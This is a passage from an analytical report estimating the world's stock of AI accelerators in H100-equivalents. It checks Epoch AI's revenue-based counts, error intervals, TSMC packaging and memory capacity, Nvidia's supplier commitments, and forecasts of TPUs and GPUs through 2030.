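Nvidia's revenue is consistent with the figure of 31 million H100e. If Blackwell made up half of that, as the Russian report on Li's work says, Nvidia had sold about 6.2 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 2.54 million by October 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue over the following eight months was probably about $160 billion, enough for roughly another 3.5 million at 2025 prices, which brings the total to about 6 million. This match doesn't confirm the prices, because Epoch AI uses similar ones. Nvidia's older chips add about 5 million H100e, so its share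 of the world total was still about two thirds.

The stock has grown a lot since June. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter. Nvidia's 1.4 million Blackwells in the quarter to October add about 3.5 million H100e, and its Rubin and Hopper chips add at least 500,000. With perhaps 1 million from other makers, the total was about 38 million H100e by the end of September. At the same pace, it would be about 43 million in early December.

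### How the errors combine

Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals for single chips span a factor of about two, about as wide as a range from a third below an estimate to a third above it.

Suppose that five makers had each sold 4 million H100e, and that each estimate could be wrong by a third, or 1.33 million. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high while others are too low. The combined error is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

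**√(5 × 1.33²) ≈ 3.0 million, or 15% of the total**

If all five errors always go in the same direction, they simply add up to 6.7 million, or 33%.

The real makers differ greatly in size, so their independent errors cancel out much less. With the shares in the table and an error of one third in each maker's estimate, the combined error is 4.6 million H100e, or 23% of the total. Nvidia's error alone is 4.4 million, so the total would be almost as uncertain even if the other estimates were exact.

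Analysts know more about Nvidia than about any other maker. Epoch AI's intervals for Nvidia's main chips are about 16% either way. If the uncertainty is 16% for Nvidia and one-third for each other maker, the total for the end of 2025 is uncertain by about 2.5 million H100e if the makers' errors are independent and 4.3 million if they all go in the same direction.

The answer is probably in between, because the estimates rely partly on the same evidence. SemiAnalysis's work informed the estimates of Nvidia's prices, Huawei's shipments and the timing of Amazon's deliveries. If its analysts tend to overestimate production, the counts for several makers are all too high.

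Errors are more strongly correlated within one maker's figures than across makers. Epoch AI's dataset has eight entries for Blackwell, one for each model in each quarter. If the estimated price of the B200 is too high, it is too high in every quarter, so the same mistake appears in five entries. If errors in the eight entries were independent, the 90% interval would be about 2.4 million to 2.7 million Blackwell chips. If they were fully correlated, it would be about 2.2 million to 3.0 million.

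Some errors cancel out. Epoch AI divides a fixed amount of Nvidia revenue between Hopper and Blackwell, so if it assigns too much to one, it assigns too little to the other.

### Have the intervals been honest?

Companies have disclosed three totals that test Epoch AI's intervals. The results are mixed:

- **Hopper:** Nvidia's figure of 4 million is well inside the range of 3.6 million to 5.1 million that comes from adding up the ends of Epoch AI's intervals. But Epoch AI had adjusted its prices to fit that figure.
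- **Blackwell:** Nvidia's figure of 3 million is slightly above the top of the range, at 2.97 million. Even if every quarter's estimate had been at its 95th percentile, the total would have been too low.
- **Trainium2:** You and colleagues gave 2 million to 3 million as a plausible range in January 2026. Amazon disclosed 1.4 million a month later.

A 90% interval should miss the true value about one time in ten, but two of these three missed. Three cases are too few to measure how reliable the intervals are, and the Trainium range wasn't formally a 90% interval. Still, the evidence suggests that Epoch AI's intervals are too narrow, especially where it had no disclosure to work from.

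The January revision raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, which fits within an error of 1.5 times either way, but no disclosure has confirmed the new figure. In April, Epoch AI found that its separate estimates of who owns the chips had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which inflated the world total in those tables by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. A Monte Carlo simulation can't account for this kind of mistake because it varies only the inputs and assumes the calculation is correct.

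The total has been more accurate than its parts because the largest known errors partly offset each other. The estimate left out Blackwells equal to about 1.2 million H100e and overcounted Trainium2s by about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI has corrected the Trainium count but not the Blackwell count, so the true total for the end of 2025 may be closer to 21 million H100e than 20 million. A range of about 16 million to 25 million seems fair for that date. The same percentage margins give about 25 million to 39 million for the middle of 2026.

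### Huawei and Cambricon

Estimates for Huawei differ mainly because there are no company accounts to check them against. Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates instead of building a revenue model, and it warns in its dataset notes against taking its Huawei intervals too literally.

For 2024, the Chinese outlet 36kr reported about 400,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, while SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated 450,000. The Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910C chips, less than half of SemiAnalysis's projection. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei imported logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory for many of its Ascend chips. If the Commerce Department left those chips out, that would explain its low total.

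Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, and 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, which together equal about 710,000 H100e. Even if the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 were right and all of them were 910Cs, the world stock would be only about 2% smaller. Huawei's computing power would be halved, however, which matters a great deal for estimates of what China can produce.

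Cambricon's numbers are firmer, though the breakdown by chip type is uncertain. Its annual report implies that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the remaining 14,000 as small chips for devices outside data centres. But both figures cover all of Cambricon's products, so some of the 14,000 could be data-centre chips from earlier stock. Other evidence supports Epoch AI's reading. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, and Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year.

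The Siyuan's speed is less certain than its sales. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit figure. Doubling the 16-bit figure from a presentation that a Chinese news outlet published would give 0.35. Cambricon's two years of sales therefore come to between 35,000 and 47,000 H100e. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. At 0.26 H100e each, they would add less than half a percent to the world stock.

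### Smuggled chips

Smuggling changes where chips are but adds almost nothing to the total. When someone smuggles an Nvidia GPU into China, Nvidia has already sold it to a buyer elsewhere and recorded the revenue. Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing up its sales total, so the chip was already counted, usually under "Other". Adding smuggled chips to that total would count them twice. When Epoch AI added smuggling estimates in April 2026, it reassigned chips from other owners to China.

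The effect is large for estimates of China's computing power. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure of about 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon, plus the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally in China, add up to about 1.12 million H100e, so the New York Times figure probably includes few or no smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much higher figure of 2.7 million H100e, which also includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A colleague of its author separately estimated 2.8 million from demand for computing power. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand estimate depends heavily on how much of the fleet is assumed to be in use. It starts from about 560,000 H100e needed to meet demand, then assumes that only 20%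 of China's total fleet is in use at any time. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. ChinaTalk considers any value in that range plausible.

### Chips that the total leaves out

Epoch AI's upper limit for the makers it omits, 10% of the world's AI computing power, was about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The omitted makers that have disclosed something seem to add up to far less:

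- **Meta:** If its "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA accelerators were 500,000, each with a tenth of an H100's power, they would equal 50,000 H100e.
- **Intel:** It forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It had missed a much smaller target the year before, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold far fewer.
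- **Groq:** It told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. The same money would buy about 20,000 H100s.

Together these come to at most about 320,000 H100e, or less than 2% of the total. Microsoft's Maia and Cerebras are harder to judge because neither company has said much about volumes. Epoch AI relies partly on memory and packaging supplies, and partly on the argument that outsiders would have heard more about any maker as large as AMD. That seems reasonable for 2025 but will be less reliable for 2026, now that Broadcom is making chips for OpenAI as well as Meta.

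The total also leaves out consumer chips. Nvidia's data-centre products have recently brought in close to 90% of its revenue, and the remaining tenth or so comes from gaming cards, workstation cards and car chips. These could make up a larger share of the raw computing power Nvidia sells, because gaming cards are cheap for their speed. But few of them are in data centres where AI companies could use them together, so adding them would make the total a worse guide to the capacity available for large models.

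### Retired chips

Epoch AI counts every chip sold since 2022 as still working. It also gives a chip's life as three to six years, so the effect of retirement on the count is easy to test by assuming first three years, then six.

If every chip lasted exactly three years, those sold in 2022 would have been gone by the end of 2025. They provided only 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the total. By the middle of 2026, the loss would have grown to about 640,000 H100e, or 2%. The share of chips lost is larger because older chips were less powerful, and those sold in 2022 made up about 4% of all chips sold by the end of 2025.

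If chips last six years, none of the chips in the dataset have retired yet. The total would then be slightly too low, because it leaves out chips that Nvidia sold before 2022 and that some other makers sold before 2024, many of which would still be running.

Retirement will matter much more to forecasts. If chips last three years, all 20 million H100e sold through 2025 will be retired by the end of 2028. If they last six years, most of that capacity will still be in use, because nearly all of it comes from chips sold in 2023 or later.

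### Does the power add up?

Electricity use can help check the chip count, because every chip needs a known amount of power, but only if it is estimated independently. Business Today reports that, according to the AI Index, AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8. The rated power of every chip in Epoch AI's January dataset also adds up to 11.8 gigawatts. The AI Index almost certainly took its figure from that dataset, so the match isn't evidence that the chip count is right.

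The larger figure depends on how much power the rest of the data centre needs. The AI Index's numbers imply that the whole data centre needs 2.5 times the power of its chips. Epoch AI uses a factor of about two, which would give 23.6 gigawatts. Both figures also assume that every chip sold is switched on and running at full power. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale to a server maker before a cloud company receives the chips, which lengthens the delay between sale and use.

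OpenAI provides a better test because it disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gets 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement is a good sign that Epoch AI converts power into computing power correctly. At the same ratio, 16 million operating H100e would need about 17 gigawatts, not including cooling.

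A remark in Nvidia's annual report offers a weak check on how many chips it sold. Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100e in 2025, or about 16% of what Nvidia sold. If Nvidia had sold twice as much, OpenAI's share would have been about 8%. Companies often single out a customer that passes 10% of revenue. Using that threshold would rule out so large an undercount, but Nvidia didn't say that it did.

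## What do factory capacity and advance orders show?

Analysts can also estimate past and future output from TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. The method's weakness is that TSMC doesn't publish this capacity or say how it divides it among customers.

### From wafers to chips

**chips = CoWoS wafers × the designer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield**

TSMC mounts finished dies and memory on these wafers, then cuts the wafers into packages. It prints the logic dies on different wafers. The yield is the share of packages that work.

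Packaging capacity can help estimate Nvidia's B300 output in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package about 66,000 wafers a month by then, or about 198,000 in the quarter. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports Morgan Stanley's forecast of Nvidia's share for 2026. If Nvidia already had that 60% share in late 2025, it got about 119,000 wafers that quarter.

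A B300 package holds two GPU dies of at least 814 square millimetres each and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each 11 millimetres square. Packed tightly, they cover a rectangle of about 54 by 52 millimetres, and 17 such rectangles fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. With four-millimetre gaps between the rectangles, only 14 fit. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95 to 99% for the older form of CoWoS and a lower yield for the form that Blackwell uses. If each wafer holds 15 packages and the yield is 92%, Nvidia's wafers would be enough for about 1.6 million B300s.

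Memory sets a separate limit. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM, which costs about $4,300 at $15 per GB. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers sold $11.2 billion of HBM worldwide that quarter, and the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share for the year at 68%. Nvidia could therefore have bought enough for about 1.6 million chips, after allowing for memory lost in failed packages. This matches the packaging figure partly by chance, since a price of $12 per GB would give 2 million chips and $18 would give 1.4 million.

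Nvidia would have sold these chips about eight weeks after packaging began, mostly between December and February. The revenue method gives just over 1 million accelerators for the quarter to October 2025 and about 1.35 million for the quarter to April 2026. The capacity count is a third higher than the roughly 1.2 million these figures imply for the months in between.

Both counts probably need correcting. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used only 84% of CoWoS capacity that quarter. If Nvidia left the same proportion of its allocation unused, it made about 1.4 million chips. The revenue model's count for Blackwell was about 15% below Nvidia's own figure, and correcting for that also gives about 1.4 million. Some chips also went into inventory, which grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $25.8 billion in April.

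### Who used the capacity in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* runs the calculation in reverse. It starts from the numbers of chips in Epoch AI's sales dataset, adds chips that were made but not yet sold, and works out how much of each component they required. It then divides by the world's supply. Its estimates for 2025 are:

| Designer | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM, by value |
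|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |
| All four | 87% | about 90% |

In 2024, Nvidia used 53% of CoWoS capacity, Google about 15% and AMD about 14%. Nvidia used 46% of HBM that year, and the four companies together used 66%. Nvidia's share of HBM then rose quickly, partly because a B300 has more than three times as much HBM as an H100, and partly because American export controls cut off most Chinese buyers in December 2024, after they had stockpiled HBM for months.

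Logic wafers were much less scarce. The four designers together used about 7% of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Nvidia alone used 5.4% and 7.4%. Apple probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates the designers' 2025 share at 12% of logic capacity and over 90% of both packaging and memory. It assumes a longer delay between making the components and selling the chips, so it compares the chips with an earlier, smaller supply.

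These shares can't confirm the revenue counts, because Epoch AI calculated them from those counts. The wafer totals provide a better check. Epoch AI's figure of 187,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000, and its 55,000 for AMD in 2025 is close to the bank's 52,000. Its 81,000 for Google in 2025 is further from JP Morgan's 96,000 for Broadcom. Some of that difference may come from chips that Broadcom made for Meta.

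The supply estimates also limit how far the revenue counts could be wrong. Nvidia's disclosure implied that Epoch AI had missed about 460,000 Blackwell chips. Making them would have taken about 33,000 CoWoS wafers, or 5% of 2025 capacity, and 4 to 6% of the year's HBM. Both amounts fit within the supply that Epoch AI couldn't assign to anyone. A Morgan Stanley forecast, reproduced by Webull, that TSMC would make 5.1 million Blackwell chips in 2025 is harder to believe. Those chips would have taken about 370,000 of the 377,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia used, leaving few for the Hopper chips that Nvidia was still making.

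### The delay between packaging and sale

Epoch AI assumes that logic wafers are finished ten weeks before the chips are sold and that packaging starts eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two thirds of the packaging for each quarter's chips to the previous quarter. TSMC's packaging capacity grew by about 70% during 2025, or 4.5% a month, so an analyst who ignored the eight-week delay would overestimate sales by about 8%.

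The delay may be getting longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

A forecast from February 2025 may show the delay. Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2 and 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) gives the bank's wafer allocations as 30,000 for Trainium2 and 16,000 for Trainium3, or about 37 and 11 chips per wafer. Trainium3 may be a larger chip, but most of its wafers were probably also due too late to become finished chips by December.

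Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast was much closer than Epoch AI's first estimate from data-centre sites, since about 1.1 million of Amazon's 1.4 million chips probably arrived in 2025. But the same Morgan Stanley table forecast 535,000 wafers for Nvidia. That is far more than Epoch AI estimates Nvidia used, whether the bank meant logic wafers (about 280,000) or CoWoS packaging wafers (about 377,000).

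### How the capacity plans of 2024 turned out

In May 2024, TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, 2024). Epoch AI puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so the plan implied about 59,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC passed that level a year early. Estimates of its 2026 capacity range from 106,000 wafers a month, reported by Tom's Hardware, to the 120,000 to 140,000 cited by TrendForce (2026), which is about twice what the plan implied.

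Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. In August 2024, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, predicted more than 65,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's sources put the result at 65,000 to 75,000. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 80,000, in Wccftech's *TSMC's AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley*, was slightly too high. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited an expectation of 90,000 for the end of 2026, which was at least 15% too low. If a plan can be wrong by a factor of two within three years, a wafer-based projection from 2024 to 2030 needs a very wide range.

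Estimates of how many chips would be made from the wafers have also been wrong. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million chips in 2026, including 2.4 million Rubins. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had probably shipped only about 175,000 to 250,000 Rubins, but its total for the year is on course to exceed the bank's estimate. Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue for the nine months to October by the price of a B300 gives about 4.6 million accelerators, and the company's forecast for the next quarter would bring the year's total to roughly 6.4 million.

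### Packaging capacity in 2027

TSMC has said that its CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. The estimates for 2027 come from analysts and industry talk:

- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month.
- Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of a 227,000 target.
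- UDN's *瑞銀按讚CoWoS台鏈* (2026) gives the bank UBS's forecast of 270,000 by the end of the year, up from 160,000 at the end of 2026. This covers the whole world, including other packaging companies.

Accelerator shipments may not grow in proportion to packaging capacity. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that 26 million accelerators will ship in 2027, up 64.5% from 2026, while Tom's Hardware's figures imply that TSMC's packaging capacity will more than double.

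Server processors are starting to use TSMC's CoWoS packaging too. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents are increasing demand for processors.

Packages are also getting larger. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to need 400,000 more CoWoS wafers in 2027 than in 2026 but to ship only about 1.4 million more GPUs. The extra wafers would be enough for about 5.5 million GPUs the size of the B300. TPUs take much less space. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek to need 393,000 wafers in a year when Google ships 8 million TPUs, or about 20 TPUs per wafer. When TSMC moves capacity from Nvidia to Google, the total number of chips rises, but total computing power may not.

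Some chips will also bypass TSMC's packaging lines, so an analyst who counts only CoWoS wafers will miss them. DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC will package 86% of high-end accelerators in 2027. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some Trainium3 chips that year, and Google plans to use it for the TPU v9 in 2028.

Packaging may not be the tightest limit either. Morgan Stanley considers memory and substrates, the boards beneath the packages, to be the real constraints, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. However, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called packaging "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

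Rising memory prices also make it harder to estimate the number of chips from memory sales. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit ($24 to $26 per GB) for the next generation, HBM4, in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. At those prices, dividing 2027 memory sales by $15 per GB would overcount the chips by at least 60%.

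### Nvidia's orders to its suppliers

Nvidia publishes how much it has committed to spend on components and manufacturing capacity. Fortune (2026) reports that the total rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026. By October 2026 it had reached $390 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and Tom's Hardware give the schedule at the two latest dates:

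| Nvidia's fiscal year, ending in January | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia has already ordered about as much for fiscal 2028 as it would need to meet its sales forecast. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year, which would bring it to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73%. Its production costs would then be $200 billion to $207 billion, close to the $203 billion it has ordered. The comparison is imprecise because some of these parts will go into chips that Nvidia sells later. For example, the $69 billion due by January is nearly twice the likely cost of what it will sell in that quarter.

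The commitments are contracts to buy parts, and how much of the total is for memory isn't public. Most of the recent increase came from memory, which is getting more expensive, so the total has grown faster than the number of chips the parts will make. If Nvidia ships the 9.1 million GPUs that DIGITIMES expects in 2027, and each has as much memory as a B300, the HBM alone would cost about $65 billion at the HBM4 price.

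DIGITIMES's forecast also implies that Nvidia will ship only 18% more GPUs in 2027, while Nvidia expects 75% more revenue. Both forecasts can be right if revenue per chip rises by nearly half, which is plausible because Rubin costs more than Blackwell and Nvidia is raising its prices. Converting the revenue forecast into chips at today's prices would therefore give far too many.

Nvidia is also paying to expand its suppliers' factories. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports deals with six companies for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. But orders for parts don't ensure customers will buy the chips. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Huang told executives in August that he was worried about the volumes Nvidia had committed to buy, because the large cloud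 companies were looking for alternatives.

### Turning gigawatts into chips

Buyers increasingly announce orders as gigawatts of power. The number of chips depends on the power each one needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

| Chip | Power needed per chip | Chips per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | about 0.9 kW | 1.15 million |
| TPU v7 | slightly more than 1 kW | just under 1 million |
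| Nvidia GPUs planned for a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio | about 2.8 kW | 350,000 |

The Trainium2 figure excludes cooling, while the Ohio figure covers the whole site's capacity. If a gigawatt of site power includes 20% for cooling, it supports only 920,000 Trainium2 chips. An analyst therefore has to know which chip the buyer will install, whether the announced power includes cooling, and how much other equipment the site will hold.

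Broadcom's commitments are the largest that its customers have expressed this way. They range from signed contracts to hopes, as MarketBeat's transcript of its June call and CRN's report on its September call show:

| Customer | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW of TPUs in 2026 | under way, with financing |
| Anthropic | 5 GW of TPUs in 2027 | signed agreement for capacity from 2027 |
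| Anthropic | 10 GW more in 2028 | Broadcom says this could happen |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW in 2027 | contract |
| OpenAI | more than 5 GW, including the next generation of chips | Broadcom's expectation |
| Meta | 1 GW, starting in late 2027 | order received |
| Meta | 3 GW in total by the end of 2028 | Broadcom's expectation |

Tan said Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, and that customers might not deploy all 30 gigawatts of capacity in that time. If those shipments are for the 30 gigawatts, Broadcom's revenue will be about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. XPUs recently made up about 73% of its AI revenue, and the same share would be $8.5 billion per gigawatt. At $13,000 to $15,500 per chip, that is 550,000 to 650,000 chips per gigawatt, well below the number for the TPU v7.

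This fits Tan's explanation that newer chips use more power and cost more, so each gigawatt contains fewer chips but brings in about the same revenue. At those rates, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts in 2027 would power about 2.8 to 3.3 million TPUs. Using the v7's ratio would give nearly 5 million, about as many as Ming-Chi Kuo expects Broadcom to supply to all its customers that year.

Amazon says Anthropic has committed to using up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. That would be 5.7 million chips if all of them were Trainium2. The actual number could be lower, because five gigawatts is a maximum and later chips will probably use more power each.

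### Forecasts in units

All of the annual unit forecasts are analysts' estimates:

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs, Mizuho (June 2026) | 4.3 million | about 11 million (implied) | over 35 million |
| TPUs, DIGITIMES (October 2026) | 3.4 million (implied) | 8.0 million | no forecast |
| TPUs, Kuo (November 2026) | no forecast | 8–9 million | 14–15 million |
| Nvidia GPUs, Fubon (July 2026) | 8.2 million | no forecast | 12.4 million |
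| Nvidia GPUs, DIGITIMES (October 2026) | 7.7 million (implied) | 9.1 million | no forecast |

The Nvidia forecasts for 2026 are higher than the revenue method's estimate of 6.4 million. The method undercounted Blackwell in 2025, and a similar error could explain most of the gap. If it undercounts 2026 by the same proportion, the true figure is about 7.5 million, close to DIGITIMES's forecast.

The Japanese bank Mizuho's figure of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026, reported by cnyes, is harder to reconcile with the total of about 3.1 million suggested by Broadcom's revenue and expected MediaTek shipments. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters total only about 1.7 million, including 441,000 in the first, so Mizuho's figure would require almost 2.6 million in the fourth.

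Packaging allocations also suggest a lower total. GMT8 Press reports that Morgan Stanley expected Broadcom to use 145,000 CoWoS wafers at TSMC in 2026. At 20 chips per wafer, that is 2.9 million chips, including some for Meta and OpenAI.

Mizuho may be counting chips when TSMC makes them, not when Broadcom ships them. This makes a large difference because TPU output is growing so fast. If Google's suppliers ship 1.6 million TPUs in the first quarter of 2027, TSMC will have started packaging about 1.1 million of them in 2026, under Epoch AI's assumption about delays. Adding these and subtracting the roughly 300,000 chips sold in early 2026 that TSMC packaged in 2025 raises the 2026 total to about 3.9 million. The remaining gap of 400,000 would disappear if Epoch AI's TPU prices were about 13% too high, which is well within their range of uncertainty.

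Mizuho's forecast of 35 million TPUs for 2028 is more than twice Kuo's, and timing can't explain the difference. At 20 TPUs per wafer, 35 million would require 1.75 million CoWoS wafers, while DIGITIMES expects all of TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million in 2027. Even if each chip needed only as much power as a v7, 35 million would need more than 35 gigawatts, while Broadcom's plans for all its customers total about 30 gigawatts over two years. MediaTek and Intel will add capacity that these figures leave out, but probably not enough to support Mizuho's forecast. Mizuho might have counted dies, since the TPU v9 has four compute dies, but cnyes's report describes the 35 million units as chips.

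The Taiwanese broker Fubon's forecast for Google is closer to Kuo's, though they disagree about the chip generation. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports that Fubon expects 12 million to 15 million TPU v9s by 2028. Kuo expects the eighth generation to make up most shipments until 2029, because Intel's packaging for the v9 will be in short supply at first. If Kuo is right, converting Fubon's number into H100e at the v9's speed would overstate the computing power, even if the number of chips were correct.

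Kuo's figures depend heavily on two customers. udn reports that he expects OpenAI to want about 12 million TPUs and Anthropic about 14 million over 2028 and 2029, together about 80% of the 30 to 33 million TPUs he expects in those years. He predicts that shipments will keep growing, to 16 to 18 million in 2029, although investors widely expect spending on AI infrastructure to peak in 2028. If either company couldn't pay for its chips, his forecast would fall by millions, even if the factories could make them all.

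## Why did one projection for 2030 run from 20 million to 400 million?

Analysts' unit forecasts stop at 2029, but in 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It concluded that chipmakers could supply enough accelerators for one developer to train a model on 100 million H100e, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They write the totals as powers of ten, so 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate they would reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030.

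Epoch AI examined four things that could stop the trend: electric power, chip production, training data and delays in communication between chips. Chip production would allow training runs of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, and power would allow 2e28 to 2e30. The range of 20 million to 400 million is therefore an estimate of how many chips factories could supply for one run. Epoch AI left open whether developers would pay for that many. It put the cost of the hardware for a 2e29 run at about $200 billion.

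### From factory output to one training run

Epoch AI projected how many GPU dies the industry would make each year and assumed that new chips would get 44% faster annually. It then added up the output of all years and estimated how much of it one developer could use:

**chips for one run = world stock in H100e × one developer's share × share of its chips used for training**

The main assumption was that output of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100% a year. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently grown at rates in that range. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45%.

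Epoch AI also used sales forecasts, adjusted for price increases. TSMC expected its AI server business to grow 50% a year. Its operating margin had been rising by about five percentage points a year, so Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow by 35%. It similarly reduced AMD's forecast of 70% a year for data-centre chips to about 60%. A footnote describes the adjustment as subtracting the rise in margin from revenue growth, but that would give 45% and 65%. The published figures make more sense if prices rise faster than margins. When a margin goes from 40% to 45%, a chip that costs the same to make becomes 9% more expensive, so 50% more revenue represents 37.5% more chips.

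A simplified version of the calculation comes close to the published result. Suppose the industry made 1.5 million H100s in 2024, the low end of the sales forecasts that Epoch AI cited, and one training run could use 26% of the world's stock, its central estimate:

| Growth in output per year | Dies made in 2030 | Dies made from 2024 to 2030 | World stock | Chips for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
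| 30% | 7.2 million | 26 million | 137 million H100e | 36 million H100e |
| 60% | 25 million | 65 million | 395 million H100e | 103 million H100e |
| 100% | 96 million | 191 million | 1.3 billion H100e | 341 million H100e |

At 60% growth, the result is almost exactly 100 million H100e, but the number of physical chips is much smaller. The whole world stock of 395 million H100e comes from 65 million dies, because a die made in 2030 would be equivalent to nine H100s.

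The result also depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year. The same 60% growth gives a world stock of 171 million H100e at the end of 2029 and 395 million at the end of 2030, 2.3 times as much.

### The range for the whole world

Epoch AI estimated that all the accelerators in the world could perform between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year, a twentyfold range even before accounting for how companies divide the chips.

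An H100 can do about 2e15 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach about 40% of their peak speed in training, which gives 2.5e22 FLOP per H100 per year. If the world range takes this into account, it corresponds to a stock of 80 million to 1.6 billion H100e. Taking 26% of each end gives 21 million to 410 million, almost exactly the published range for one run. Uncertainty about one developer's share therefore seems to have added very little to the spread.

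The range probably didn't come from wafers either, although Epoch AI discussed them just before giving it. Epoch AI estimated that the industry was making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that output would grow by 5 to 20% a year, for a total of 10 million to 37 million wafers by 2030. About 20% of these would go to data-centre GPUs. At 28 good H100 dies per wafer, that would be enough for 56 million to 207 million dies, which is less than a fourfold range.

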